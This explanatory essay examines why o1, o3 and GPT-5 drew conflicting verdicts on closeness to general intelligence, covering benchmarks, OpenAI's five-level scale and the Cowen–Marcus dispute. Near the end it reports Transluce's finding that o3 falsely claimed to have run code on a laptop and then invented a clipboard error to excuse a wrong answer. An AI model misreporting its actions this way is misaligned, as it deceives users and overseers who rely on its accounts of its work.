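# Why o1, o3 and GPT-5 received conflicting verdicts on how close they were to general intelligence

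## The three models and the verdicts passed on them

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released three generations of reasoning models between September 2024 and August 2025: o1, o3 and GPT-5. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. Each release reopened the argument over how close such systems were to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI broadly means a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, but much of the disagreement comes from people defining it in several incompatible ways.

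The verdicts differed widely. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025): "I think it is AGI, seriously." Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took that score as clear evidence that the leading models fell far short of human-level general intelligence. In October, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), on a scale where 100% means AGI.

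Cowen and ARC Prize could both be right about what they saw. In Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), one of Cowen's test questions was why early works by the painter David Burliuk sell for more than late ones. ARC Prize gave o3 small coloured grids and asked it to work out a hidden rule. Each then reached a verdict, meaning a public statement that places a model on a scale or on one side of a line. They used different criteria, meaning rules for turning evidence about a model into a verdict.

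### How a reasoning model works

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and spends roughly the same computation on each. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) explained that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in the summer of 2024, began its reply at once. A hard problem therefore got little more computation than an easy one unless the reply was long. Written intermediate steps, usually called a chain of thought, each add computation, and the model can draw on them when it produces the next line.

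Researchers first obtained chains of thought by prompting models for them. Slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, describe how the field got from there to o1. In reinforcement learning, the developer trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes several complete solutions to a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition sum or a coding task, and the program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes chains that end in a right answer more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle repeats with new problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model whose makers published their method, wrote 16 solutions per question, and its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together during training.

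OpenAI has disclosed much less about its own method. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails. Outsiders have guessed at the rest, and they disagree. *o1 a technical primer*, on the Alignment Forum, describes a model that has no explicit search algorithm but learned in training to search within its chain of thought. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, speculated in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 searches through many possible chains of thought while a second model evaluates them. On either account, the score depends on how much searching the tester pays for.

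Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. A tester can raise it by letting the chain of thought run longer or by sampling many attempts and choosing among them. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, at least one of 64 attempts is right about 96% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model tends to repeat its errors, and the tester still needs a way to pick out the right answer. The simplest method is a majority vote over the final answers. It raised Minerva, an older Google model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, though according to the Stanford slides the gain levels off before 100 samples.

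On the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school students, o1's score rose with the number of attempts OpenAI gave it per problem. It solved 74% of problems with one attempt, 83% with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. OpenAI's statement that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the country rests on the 93% score, so it compares students who answer each question once with a system that generates a thousand answers and submits the one scored highest. More attempts also raised scores in competitive programming. A version of o1 with extra training for programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

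Users and testers make the same choice through an effort setting, usually low, medium or high, which controls how long the model reasons. On ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier set of ARC puzzles, the released o3 solved 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. A score reported for "o3" without its effort setting could be either of these.

### The versions that people judged

The names cause trouble of their own, because "o1", "o3" and "GPT-5" each cover more than one system.

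- 12 September 2024: o1-preview. OpenAI put this early version into ChatGPT while it finished the full o1. Most of the headline results in the announcement belong to the full o1, which the public could not yet use. With one attempt per AIME problem, o1-preview solved 45%, against 74% for o1.
- 5 December 2024: o1. TechTarget gives this as the date of the full model's general availability.
- 20 December 2024: o3-preview. OpenAI announced o3 and presented ARC Prize's test results, but it did not release the model. Reports from that winter call it simply "o3". It handled text only, and OpenAI had trained it on part of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.
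- 16 April 2025: o3. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from o3-preview. It accepts images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat, and users cannot buy the amount of test-time compute that the preview had in December. It can also search the web and run code in the middle of its reasoning, as OpenAI (2025) explained at the launch. A variant that reasons for longer, o3-pro, followed on 10 June.
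- 7 August 2025: GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model named "GPT-5 thinking" for hard ones, and a router that picks between them. The router goes by the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the thinking model as the successor to o3.
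- 7 August 2025: GPT-5 Pro. This is GPT-5 thinking with parallel test-time compute. In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 prompts, outside experts preferred its answers to those of ordinary GPT-5 thinking 67.8% of the time.

The name "GPT-5" is especially imprecise because a router chooses which model answers. Hendrycks and colleagues tested it in "Auto" mode, where some answers may come from the fast model. OpenAI ran its own benchmarks at high reasoning effort, which it describes as the upper bound of what a user might experience.

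### The verdicts

Besides Cowen, ARC Prize and Hendrycks, several others judged how close the models were to general intelligence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, placed o1 on the company's five-level scale at a public event in September 2024 and again at a developer conference, transcribed in Latent Space's *DevDay 2024*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attacked Cowen's claim a day after it appeared, in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (Marcus 2025). Six months later he co-authored *A Definition of AGI*. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, took a middle position in a passage that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

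METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, pays programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5, read from METR's April 2026 chart. In August 2025, METR had estimated about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports GPT-5's puzzle scores.

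| Date | Judge | Model version | Kind of evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 September 2024 | Sam Altman, reported by Axios | o1, with only o1-preview and o1-mini released | Developer's declaration | At the beginning of level 2 of 5 |
| October 2024 | Sam Altman, transcribed by Latent Space | o1 | Developer's declaration | "Clearly" at level 2, but unlike AGI in a few important ways |
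| 20 December 2024 | ARC Prize | o3-preview | Puzzle test | 75.7% and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at two levels of compute; not yet AGI |
| 16 April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, on Marginal Revolution | o3 | Expert impression | AGI |
| 17 April 2025 | Marcus | o3 | Expert criticism | Cowen's claim is wrong |
| 20 April 2025 | Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison | o3 | Expert impression | Unsure about AGI; "Jagged AGI" |
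| 22 April 2025 | ARC Prize | o3, low and medium effort | Puzzle test | 41% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1; under 3% on ARC-AGI-2 |
| April and August 2025 | METR | o3, then GPT-5 | Timed software tasks | About 1½ hours, then about 2¼ hours |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 with reasoning | Paid work | As good as experts or better in roughly half of cases |
| August 2025 | ARC-AGI scores in *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* | GPT-5, high effort | Puzzle test | 65.7% on ARC-AGI-1; 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 |
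| October 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | GPT-5, Auto mode | Psychometric profile | 57% |

These verdicts all concern past systems. Much stronger models have appeared since, and OpenAI has withdrawn o3 from ChatGPT. By February 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's newest model, had reached 12 hours.

### Three questions to ask of each verdict

Such different verdicts are easier to compare when we know which humans each judge measured the model against, which tasks the judge used, and how the judge combined the results.

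Evaluators compared the models with different kinds of people, a difference that the term "human-level" obscures. OpenAI compared o1 with experts who hold doctorates on GPQA, a set of science questions, and with gifted teenagers on the AIME. For GPT-5, it chose professionals from more than 40 occupations. Hendrycks and colleagues use a single well-educated adult and expressly reject a comparison with the combined knowledge of all such adults. Chollet has in mind regular people with no special training. A model that knows more law than most physicists and more physics than most lawyers will look superhuman beside either of them in general conversation, but it may still do worse than each in their own field. OpenAI warned that outperforming the experts on GPQA did not make o1 more capable than a person with a doctorate in all respects.

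Chollet looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and would grant AGI only when nobody can invent any more of them. OpenAI compares its models with professionals on work that people need training to do. A model can do well on OpenAI's tasks and badly on Chollet's, so the two results do not contradict each other. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction between human-level AI and "economy-level" AI. They measure only the former and do not offer their score as a forecast of automation. Lee cautions that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while much real work is neither.

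Who picked the tasks, and when, also matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades rival definitions of AGI, credits the ten-domain scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues with a structure that psychologists had settled in advance. Nobody can quietly narrow it afterwards to the areas where a system does well. Cowen instead told readers to try o3 on many questions of their own.

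A verdict can depend as much on how results are combined as on the results themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing new long-term memories, an uneven set of abilities they call a jagged profile. They weighted their ten domains equally, which produced a total of 57%. Scoring by the weakest domain would have produced zero. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) objects to the equal weights for this reason, and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, however well it scores elsewhere. Chollet's rule is stricter than an average, because he would not call a model generally intelligent while there is still a supply of easy tasks it fails. Mollick did not combine the strengths and weaknesses into a score, and used the term "jagged AGI" to describe the unevenness.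 Cowen wrote "I know it when I see it" and dismissed benchmarks.

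## OpenAI's ratings of its own models

OpenAI rated o1 on a scale of its own. Bloomberg reported the scale on 11 July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out, after OpenAI had presented it to employees at a company meeting. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the five levels from a document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which are capable of "human-level problem-solving".
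3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with invention.
5. Organizations, which can do all the work of an organization.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, quotes a longer wording of level 2, which requires a reasoner to do "basic problem-solving tasks as well as a human" who has a doctorate but "doesn't have access to any tools". Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI's systems were then at level 1 and nearly at level 2.

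The two wordings set different standards. "Human-level" could mean the level of an ordinary adult. The longer version compares the model with someone who has a doctorate, but only on basic problems that the person solves without tools, presumably including reference books and computers. It doesn't specify whether the doctorate has to be in the subject of the problem. Matching a chemist on a legal puzzle is much easier than matching the same chemist on chemistry questions.

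Neither wording includes a test, a score or a group of people to beat, so o1 had no published pass mark to meet. Axios suspected that "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to define as AGI.

### What Altman said about o1

Altman first placed o1 on the scale at a T-Mobile event in San Francisco on 18 September 2024, six days after the release of o1-preview. Axios (2024) reported him as saying that o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second. McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, on the same talk, lists reasoners as "emerging with O1". Both reports paraphrase this part of the talk. Both include his comparison of o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, so he was presenting o1 as an early member of a new line.

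The best record of Altman's exact words is a recording of OpenAI's developer conference about two weeks later. A commentator who builds AI tests included the passage in the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*, made within two days of the event. Asked how close OpenAI was to AGI, Altman said that "we clearly got to level two with O1". He called o1 a very smart model that could do "really quite impressive cognitive tasks", and he named no test. His rating had gone from "the beginning of" level 2 to "clearly" level 2 two months before the full o1 was released.

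### o1's launch results

The results OpenAI had published for o1 on 12 September are the natural evidence for checking the claim. Three of the tests include a human comparison. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute unless it stated otherwise.

| Test | Attempts | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | One per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | Strong American high-school students |
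| AIME 2024 | Majority vote over 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% | The same |
| GPQA Diamond | One per question | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | Experts with doctorates, recruited by OpenAI |
| GPQA Diamond | Majority vote over 64 | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% | The same |
| Codeforces contests (simulated) | Up to 10 submissions | 11th percentile | 62nd percentile | 89th percentile | Competitors on the Codeforces website |

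GPQA Diamond fits the level 2 wording best, because OpenAI had people with doctorates answer the same science questions. OpenAI's post says o1 was the first model to beat them, though its text does not give their score. The conference video puts the average for doctorate-level scholars at around 60%. Repeated attempts contributed to the AIME result but made little difference on GPQA Diamond, where voting across 64 attempts raised o1's score by less than one point.

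The average combines very different scores across subjects. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. If the experts scored about 60% in every subject, which is only a guess, o1 was far ahead of them in physics and barely ahead in chemistry. It beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by under 8 in biology. One plausible explanation is that long chains of thought help more with questions that require reasoning than with those that require recall.

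The other two tests are weaker evidence about level 2 because neither compares o1 with people who hold doctorates. o1's results on both are impressive and far above GPT-4o's, but a doctorate doesn't make someone good at either kind of contest.

All three tests also give the model a fully stated problem with an answer that a checker can mark. People with doctorates spend much of their working time on problems that nobody has properly stated or solved. The video mentions SciCode, where a model has to write code for real scientific research problems. SciCode has 80 main problems made up of 338 smaller ones, and o1-preview scored 7.7%. The video's author thinks this belongs to level 4 rather than level 2, which is fair given the word "basic".

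The same commentator defends Altman. He thinks it had become easier to invent a reasoning problem that o1 solves and an educated adult fails than one that the adult solves and o1 fails, even though his own test, SimpleBench, consists of problems on which people beat the models. He is comparing how easy each kind of problem is to find, but "as well as a human" could equally mean that a model should rarely fail where a person succeeds, and OpenAI never settled which it meant.

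The results support the narrower claim that o1 answered difficult science questions at least as well as people with doctorates, but they don't establish "human-level problem-solving" in general. In OpenAI's comparisons, human trainers preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis but not for some language tasks.

### Whether the levels form a scale

Even if o1 was a reasoner, that would not mean it was two-fifths of the way to general intelligence. The five levels can be read as different uses of AI rather than degrees of one ability. A taxi driver acts independently all day without solving doctorate-level problems, and a supermarket chain can run well without inventing anything. AI systems might also gain later abilities before earlier ones, such as running a routine business (level 5) before being able to help invent anything (level 4). In that case, we could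 infer little from a system's level about how much was left to do.

Google DeepMind published a different scale in 2023, with the levels "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman". The levels describe how well a system performs across a wide range of tasks, so a system at a higher level does the same tasks better. Goldman notes that Google DeepMind placed the chatbots of the time at "emerging" and held that no system had reached a higher level.

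The best case for OpenAI's order is about engineering. An agent has to take many steps, each dependent on the ones before it, so it needs to plan and to notice its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning on chains of thought trains both skills. Altman argued at the T-Mobile event that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly", and o3, released seven months later, could use tools while it reasoned. The conference video also presents the levels as rising in difficulty, though its author would not have trusted an o1 agent with his credit card unless it was 99.99% accurate.

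That is decent evidence for putting reasoners before agents, but much weaker evidence for the order of the top levels. Altman said at the developer conference that he was less certain about the step from agents to systems that speed up scientific discovery, and the published descriptions don't explain why a system must be able to invent before it can do an organization's work. The levels are probably best read as OpenAI's forecast of the order in which abilities would arrive.

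### The objection that reasoning models do not reason

A more basic objection to the level 2 claim is that these models only appear to reason. Its best-known support came from six researchers at Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, argued that mathematics benchmarks are a poor test, because models may have seen the problems in training and because the difficulty is hard to control. They used four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules:

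- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers along a line with one empty space, in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, and never leave an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is present.
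- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order.

A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move meant failure. Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They chose these models because their chains of thought are visible. They also tested a smaller DeepSeek model and o3-mini, a small relative of o3, but not o1 or o3. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

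The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the easiest puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, which differed between models, both kinds scored close to zero. Near that point the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference.

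The results also varied oddly between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, sometimes making an error as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the models were relying on solutions they had seen in training, which is the strongest evidence in the study for the objection.

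Replies followed within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. In the original study, Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. They have since restricted the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but reply that the models mostly failed even on solvable versions, from three pairs upwards.

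Lawsen's other main complaint was about length. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the full list of moves only up to 12 or 13 disks. But Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, so the limit can't be the cause. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". This doesn't fit the errors very well, because stopping early would leave the list incomplete rather than introduce wrong moves. In the ten-disk puzzle, which needs 1,023 moves, the first wrong move typically came within the first 100 or so.

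Lawsen also asked several models, including o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are common in training data, so a model could be reproducing one. The test shows that the models can write out the method as a program, but not whether they can carry out the steps themselves.

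In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) reran both disputed puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They removed the problem of length in Tower of Hanoi by asking for only a few moves at a time, but the model still struggled with about eight disks or more. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it did far better than the Apple results would suggest. It reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. At least for this model, fairer tests eliminated most of the River Crossing failure but not the Tower of Hanoi failure.

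Occasional slips may explain much of what remains. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *T* moves without error with probability *p*^*T*. At 99% accuracy per move, it would finish the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time and the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation on a ten-disk puzzle with the disks relabelled at random, so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell with the number of moves requested, much as a model of accumulating random errors predicts. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes many failures on long puzzles to faulty execution rather than an inability to plan. A constant error rate can't explain all the failures, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with twelve disks even though it got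 past move 100 with ten.

Newer models have the same weakness, but it appears on longer problems. GPT-5 scored about 72% on the hard problems in *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of algorithmic puzzles. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two leading models on logic circuits that take many steps to evaluate. On the deepest circuits, they were right 1% of the time unaided and 88% when they could run code.

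This evidence does little to weaken the level 2 claim, because level 2 compares a model with a person who has no tools, and Shojaee and colleagues report no human results. Few people with doctorates could recite 255 moves without a mistake, but that would not show that they cannot reason. Willison's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* treats the study as a more thorough example of the trick questions that expose language models' failings. The three-pair River Crossing result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claim, since a patient adult can solve the puzzle, but o1 was not among the models that failed it.

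The findings matter more for level 3, because an agent has to complete long sequences of actions and even infrequent errors add up. METR estimated that o1 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take humans about 40 minutes, which suggests how long a sequence it could handle.

### Why level 2 was never a claim of AGI

None of the five levels mentions AGI, which OpenAI's 2018 charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Level 2 is a lower standard. It does not require autonomy, which begins at level 3, and a model only has to solve basic problems as well as people do. A system could therefore meet level 2 without being able to do any job.

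Goldman asked which level would count as AGI and found no answer. At the developer conference, Altman said that o1 did not feel like AGI "in a few important ways", and that most of the audience would probably not call a level 3 system AGI either. He said that speeding up scientific discovery was a very important part of AGI for him, which suggests that he would place AGI at around level 4.

The definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. Goldman expected a declaration of AGI to benefit OpenAI. The conference video argues that this clause created an incentive to make the definition as hard to meet as possible, and raises the possibility that it prompted the five levels. Microsoft had the more obvious reason to want a demanding definition, because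 it stood to lose its licences. Neither Goldman nor the video offers evidence that the clause shaped the scale, but it is a reason not to treat OpenAI as a disinterested judge of its own models.

On 20 January 2025, as rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, Altman posted: "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). OpenAI had announced o3 a month earlier, so the denial covered o3-preview as well as o1. In a blog post earlier in January, though, Altman had said he was confident that OpenAI could build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

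Altman again declined to call a model AGI in August 2025, at a press briefing before the launch of GPT-5. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that talking to GPT-5 felt like talking to a "PhD-level expert in any topic", which goes well beyond the basic problems of level 2. In the fullest account of his remarks on AGI, Windows Central quotes him as calling GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent". But he thought it still lacked something important to AGI as most people define it. His main example was that it is "not a model that continuously learns as it's deployed". Semafor and Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) report the same reason.

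He was right that GPT-5's underlying model does not change as people use it, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave it zero for storing new long-term memories. But neither the charter's definition nor the five levels include continual learning. Arguably, a system needs it to outperform people at most jobs, since employees learn on the job, but that would make it a means of meeting the charter's definition rather than a separate test.

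By August 2025, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed three criteria: performance on most economically valuable work, the five levels, and learning after deployment. GPT-5 could do well on one and badly on another. Altman seemed to have lost patience with the term "AGI". *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025) reports that he told CNBC that month, "I think it's not a super useful term." In 2026 he published new principles for the company, which *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes as placing less weight on AGI than the charter had.

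## Commentators who said o3 was AGI

Altman declined to call any of the three models AGI, but on 6 December 2024, the day after o1's general release, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote on X that in his opinion "we have already achieved AGI", and that o1 made this even clearer. He conceded that OpenAI had nothing "better than any human at any task", but said it had something "better than most humans at most tasks". Windows Central reproduced the post with its date, and Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism, quoted it at length in The NESS's *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024).

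This standard is lower than it sounds, because most people can't program, read a contract in Japanese or balance a chemical equation. A system with moderate ability in everything would beat most humans at most tasks without matching any specialist. Al-Sibai, reporting the claim for Futurism, expected critics to call the definition convenient and unconventional. Novella thought the claim "somewhat reasonable" under that definition, but he rejected the definition. He argued that language models are brittle, meaning they are easy to push into failure, and that they only rework what people have already produced. He preferred to call them narrow AI with many purposes.

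When OpenAI previewed o3 two weeks later, some people immediately asked whether it was AGI. Chollet said it was not (Fortune, 2024). Cowen made the best-known claim that o3 was AGI, on the day OpenAI released it to the public.

### Cowen's argument

Cowen made his case in two short blog posts, on 16 and 17 April 2025. He did not set it out formally, but it amounts to this:

1. A person can judge how intelligent o3 is by asking it many questions.
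2. On a vast array of topics, o3 answers better than people do, often including experts.
3. AGI does not have to be much smarter than that.
4. Therefore o3 is AGI.

Cowen's third step was for readers to ask themselves, after trying the model, "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" This is a reasonable guard against raising the standard for AGI as models improve. Someone who in 2015 would have called o3's answers proof of AGI should at least explain why those answers no longer count.

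Cowen's three sample questions for the second step were the one about Burliuk's paintings, why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He wrote in Marginal Revolution that even human experts have a hard time doing as well as o3 on these questions, and that he had talked to the man at the centre of the Burliuk market. That conversation is his best evidence because it involves a real expert, but it is a single case, and Cowen published neither the expert's answer nor a comparison.

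The questions are good tests of breadth. The one about Knoxville requires some knowledge of tariffs, supply chains and the local economy, and very few people could give decent answers to all three questions. But none of them has an agreed answer, so it is hard to say how often o3 gets such questions right.

Cowen deliberately left out three kinds of evidence, including benchmarks, which he dismissed with "blah blah blah" without giving a reason. One possible reason is that developers can train a model towards a well-known benchmark but not towards whatever questions an economist happens to think of.

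He also admitted that o3 makes mistakes and that some questions trick it, typically ones that are simple for humans. He thought this did not matter much because he was comparing o3 with people overall, so it could fail some easy questions and still be far ahead.

Economic effects were irrelevant to Cowen's claim for a different reason. He has long argued that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly. He did not expect securities prices to move much on the news. In a July 2025 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2025), he blamed slow institutions for the delay and added that most jobs involve the physical world, where robots are still far behind. His position is coherent and has some support from economic history, but it means that an unchanged economy can't count against his claim.

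By the time of that interview, Cowen also had a definition. He said o3 met the original meaning of AGI, which he took to be a system that passes the Turing test and matches expert humans on intellectual tasks. In the Turing test, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. This definition improves on "I know it when I see it" because other people can check it. It is also harder for o3 to meet, because if "intellectual tasks" means all of them, the easy questions that o3 gets wrong count against it.

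### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

Four days after Cowen's first post, Ethan Mollick published a more guarded verdict in *On Jagged AGI* (2025). Cowen had mostly asked o3 questions, but Mollick gave it tasks. About a year earlier, he had asked GPT-4 for marketing slogans for a cheese shop. He asked o3 to write 20 slogans, choose the best one by its own criteria, draw up financial and marketing plans, design a logo and build a mock-up of the shop's website. It did all this from one prompt in less than two minutes, searching the web and writing code as it worked. Mollick was also impressed by how well it guessed where a photograph was taken, and by how it worked out what an unlabelled spreadsheet contained and wrote a statistical report on it.

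Mollick then gave o3 an altered version of a well-known riddle. In the original, a father and son are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In Mollick's version, no father dies, and the surgeon says that he or she *can* operate on the boy. That leaves nothing to explain, but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. Mollick thought the original had appeared so often in o3's training data that o3 missed the changes.

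The riddle is weaker evidence than it looks, because several commenters on Mollick's newsletter, One Useful Thing, made the same mistake or assumed that "can" was a typo. A good comparison would require knowing how many people fail the riddle.

Mollick said "I really don't know" whether o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 were AGI, given the problems with defining the term. He thought people could credibly see them as "Jagged AGI", meaning that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people work and live, but so unreliable that it often takes a human expert to find out where they work and where they don't.

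Mollick and Cowen largely agree about what o3 could do. Cowen mentions its failures but sets them aside, while Mollick includes them in his verdict. But "Jagged AGI" has no clear threshold either, since Mollick does not specify how many superhuman areas are enough. One reader asked whether the phrase was intellectually honest when o3 plainly fell short of OpenAI's charter definition. The reply, apparently from Mollick, was that the charter sets a very high bar compared with other definitions, and that existing AI would have a serious impact over time even if it never improved. The claim about impact may be true, but it doesn't settle whether o3 is generally intelligent.

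### Replies to Cowen

Gary Marcus and Bill Benzon, who blogs about the mind and computation, replied on 17 April. Marcus rejected nearly everything Cowen had written. Benzon, in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), was willing to believe that o3's performance was spectacular, even after applying what he called "the fanboy discount" to Cowen's enthusiasm. Like Cowen, he did not much care whether anyone called o3 AGI.

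Marcus's main factual complaint was that o3 is unreliable. He cited Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic, who had found that o3 got only about 87% of a set of addition problems right. Ordinary software gets them all right. Marcus does not mention whether o3 could run code in Fraser's test. If it could not, the errors would tell us little about intelligence, since people also use calculators for large sums, but if code was available, they would mean that o3 failed to use it when needed.

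He also pointed to work by Transluce, a company that studies how AI models behave, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025). Transluce held more than 1,000 conversations with a pre-release version of o3 that had no way to run code. In 71 of them, o3 wrote that it could run code on its own laptop. One user asked for a random prime number and got a number divisible by 3. When the user challenged it, o3 first wrote that it had checked the number with software, and later that a clipboard error had caused the mistake. Transluce was looking for surprising behaviour, partly with AI agents built to draw it out, so ordinary users would not see these claims at the same rate.

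OpenAI's own tests give a better idea of the scale of the problem. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports results on PersonQA, a set of factual questions about real people.

| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 47% | 59% |
| Hallucinations (invented answers) | 16% | 33% |

OpenAI explains that o3 makes more claims, and therefore more true ones and more false ones. If both rows are shares of all the questions, o1 left about 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%, and about 75% of the answers o1 gave were right, compared with 64% of o3's. A user who asked both models the same questions would learn more from o3 and might well be more impressed by it, even though each of its answers deserved less trust.

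Cowen could reply that he was comparing o3 with people, and hardly anyone could answer 59% of such questions from memory, so o3 still wins easily on knowledge. But a human expert who does not know something can usually say so, whereas o3 made up answers a third of the time, which would make a human adviser hard to trust. The evidence supports Cowen's view of how much o3 knows, but it also supports Marcus's doubts about its reliability.

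The dispute over easy failures is mostly about definitions. Marcus says the classic standard for AGI is a system that can do anything cognitive that a human can, and he complains that Cowen ignored it and the rest of the literature, including the work of the people who coined the term. Under that standard, a single simple task that o3 can't learn to do is enough to show that it isn't AGI, whereas under Cowen's it is one failure among many successes. More testing would not settle the dispute, because the two men already agree that such failures exist.

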